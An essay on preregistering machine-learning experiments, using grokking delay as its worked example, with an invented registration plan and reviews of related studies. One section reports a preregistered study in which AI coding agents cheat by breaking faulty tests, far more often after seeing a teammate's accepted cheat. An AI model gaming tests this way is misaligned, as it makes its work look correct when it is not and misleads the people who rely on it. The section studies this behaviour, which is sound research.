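In theory, the delay in grokking is inversely proportional to weight decay, so it should be ten times shorter at $\lambda = 1$ than at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the sweep from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the average time to generalize fell only sixfold, from 12,700 steps to 2,100. But suppose the networks needed about 920 steps to fit their training data, and the researcher starts counting from there. The delay is then about 11,780 steps at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,180 at $\lambda = 1$, which is the tenfold drop. (The figure of 920 is chosen to make these two values fit, but the values at 0.3 and 0.5 then also fit to within 6%.)

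A researcher who saw the results first could justify either way of counting, and the choice would decide whether the theory passed. An invented registration for a new test might read:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The delay is inversely proportional to $\lambda$ |
| Fixed settings | Addition modulo 97, 40% of the table, one-layer transformer, full-batch AdamW, $\eta = 0.001$, weights multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update |
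| Range | $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Seeds | 20 per value, each with its own initial weights and training examples |
| Outcome | Updates between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy |
| Threshold | Test accuracy must stay at 99% for 1,000 updates |
| Stopping time | When a run meets the threshold, or after 100,000 updates |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash; the paper reports how many |
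| Result against the claim | The median delay at 0.1 is less than 6 or more than 11 times the median at 0.8 (the prediction is 8) |
| No verdict | At any $\lambda$, half the runs or more fail to generalize in time |

The median is useful here because a run that reaches the time limit still counts as a long delay. Twenty seeds should be enough to tell a ratio of 8 from one of 6. Even with the 18% variation between seeds that Kataria found near the boundary of grokking, the ratio of two medians would have a standard error of about 7%.

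This claim includes its range of $\lambda$. Bell and Kampman suggest treating hyperparameter ranges as auxiliary hypotheses, so a failure at $\lambda = 0.8$ would count against the claim but a failure at $\lambda = 2$ would not.

A researcher could still try many seeds and then register the best ones. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a classifier for Chinese legal texts, rules this out by drawing its 18 main seeds and 12 backups from a random number generator whose starting value was part of the hash of an earlier registration.

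### Trials in machine learning

Some of the first attempts to bring preregistration to machine learning were workshops. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS hosted a pilot in 2020 and a second workshop in 2021. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes the format. Authors submit a paper without results, reviewers judge the reasoning and the experimental design, and the authors run the experiments only after acceptance. The organizers hoped this would get more negative results published, so that other groups would not waste time repeating the same experiments.

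PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers. Most of their titles concern new methods or applications, such as hand tracking and video generation, and none concerns how learning progresses during training. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) noted in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that the 2019 and 2021 workshops did not yet seem to have led to publications or changed practice.

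*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter form of preregistration without peer review. Before training, the researcher fills in the first part of a form, which covers the question, outcome, data, measure of success and baselines. The researcher fills in the second part before the model is evaluated on the test data.

One of their examples shows why the plan should specify the measure of success. A model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tried both could easily publish only the first result.

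To test the form, Hofman and colleagues interviewed machine-learning researchers who had used it in a practice exercise, and judged that several might have produced biased performance estimates without it. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because interviews can't measure how much bias the form prevents.

Their rule about what a researcher may do before registering is also useful for training experiments. Researchers may check for missing values or the range of a variable, but may not examine relationships between the inputs and the outcome. The equivalent for a toy network would be to check that the code runs and time an update, without looking at the effect being studied.

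### Experiments that cost a dollar

Vaccaro argues for preregistering an even cheaper kind of research, in which language models take part in behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people. The paper lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that a researcher could adjust after seeing results, including the model version, the wording of the prompt, the tools and memory an agent gets, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. Some have close counterparts in training experiments, such as giving one condition more computation or rerunning only failed runs.

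As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate toward it. Nine models, five questions and several variations in prompts and analysis gave 2,430 combinations. On a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Much of this range may reflect real differences between the models rather than noise. But a paper that reported three models in agreement would look robust even if the other six had disagreed.

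Vaccaro's registration template requires exact model versions, the full text of every prompt and a statement that data collection has not begun. Researchers must also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried. The plan can have stages if it sets the rules for moving between them in advance, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. Researchers studying grokking could register a plan to double the time limit if too few runs generalize.

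The economist John Horton and two colleagues object that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. They argue that it works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because when another version costs almost nothing, researchers can try hundreds without having to mention them in the published paper. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because the code reproduces only the version they kept.

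Vaccaro is right about the risk, but quick, inexpensive experiments also make registration easier to cheat, because anyone can run a thirty-second experiment before registering it. They also let an honest researcher explore freely and then, for another dollar, repeat the promising result under a registered plan.

### Seventeen registered experiments on cheating

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered a whole series of experiments with AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

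Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's code repository. The protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and included a predicted range for each result. Vaid chose the sample sizes by simulation, using rates from earlier experiments, and dated any amendments.

The registration did not cover the pooled analysis behind Vaid's largest estimate, that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. Vaid planned that analysis after the experiments. Vaid also revised the cheat-detection program after the first experiment, in which 22% of its flags were wrong. Vaid discloses both facts in the paper, but readers cannot yet compare it with the protocols, which Vaid will release only with the published article.

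The results also depended heavily on the instructions and the model. With no cheat in view, 4 of 68 agents cheated when told they were part of a team, and 30 of 68 cheated when told instead that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so a registered study of that model alone would have found no effect. Vaid found these differences by running many registered experiments, each of which could follow up on the last.

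### Registered studies of training

Vaid's agents were already trained, but studies of training dynamics have also been preregistered. In *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), language models with 11.5 million weights learned a simple rule and then lost it. By update 925, they preferred "she" after "Sue cried because" and were 94% accurate on new examples. By update 3,500, accuracy was close to zero because the models had gone back to "he", which is more common in their web training text.

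Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions, of which 22 were correct, 12 were wrong, and 8 could not be scored because a check on the measurement or the experiment had failed. They had also specified seven results that would refute parts of their account, and two of them occurred. In one case, they had expected accuracy to end below 50% in every run on web text, but one run ended at 77%. In the other, adding many more sentences that supported the rule did not bring it back.

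That failure became one of the paper's main findings, that removing a rule's support destroys the rule but adding support does not restore it. Without the registration, readers could not have known that the experiment had missed its target.

Two other studies preregistered their training experiments. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) covers 32 pretraining runs, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) tests the effect of using each mini-batch several times in a row. Its plan excluded any setting whose best learning rate was at the edge of the range tested, which is normally a sensible rule. But the final stage compared only two learning rates, so the best one was always at the edge and the rule would have excluded every setting.

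A preregistered grokking study had more serious problems. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 64 networks to find out whether independently trained networks become more or less alike when they grok. Their plan required each similarity score to match in float32 and float64 to within one part in a million. Ordinary rounding in a sum over 227,313 weights can produce differences dozens of times larger, so every pair failed, and the registered verdict was "undetermined".

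The scores were also wrong because of a bug in how the program matched networks before comparing them. It rearranged the hidden units of one network to match the other, but moved only the weights, not the biases, which changed what the network computed. A test had missed this because it used the same faulty code to scramble a network and to restore it. In a better kind of check, Ootani varied weight decay, which should affect grokking, and confirmed that the measured success rate changed.

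The design also used only one random choice of training examples for each training-set size. None of the 16 networks trained on 25% of the addition table generalized, compared with 11 of 16 at 30% and all 16 at 40%, but the difference could partly reflect which examples the networks saw. Registration did not prevent any of these mistakes, though it made them easier to find. Opus and Lu list seven departures from their plan, including several controls that they never ran.

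Their plan, like those of Vaid and of Li and Sreedhar, was in a code repository. This is weaker proof of when the plan was written than a public registry would be, because a repository's owner can rewrite its history, including the dates.

### Exploration before registration

Many findings about toy networks begin as surprises, which researchers cannot register in advance. Søgaard and colleagues present this and other objections as a dialogue. One speaker worries that registration will favour safe predictions over open-ended work. Researchers could also explore first, register only the hypothesis that looks promising and never mention the others, which would make publication bias worse. The other speaker replies that exploratory work need not be registered, as long as authors label it as exploratory.

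*Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) is a good example of reporting a preregistered experiment, because it gives the registered results first and marks every later addition as exploratory.

Søgaard and colleagues also point out that language research has no clear moment for registering a study. Clinical trials are registered before the first patient receives treatment, but language researchers mostly work with existing datasets that they may already have explored. Training experiments have less of this problem because new seeds produce new results. A researcher can explore with seeds 1 to 20, then register a hypothesis and test it with seeds 21 to 40. This shows whether the effect was due to luck with the first seeds.

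A registered study of one combination of settings still supports a claim only about that combination. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole multiverse, with the ranges of all the settings and a rule for combining the results. For the grokking example, the researcher could test the predicted ratio in a random sample of learning rates, dataset sizes and network widths. The plan would also have to name the combinations in which the prediction should hold, because otherwise the researcher could choose them after seeing where it succeeded.
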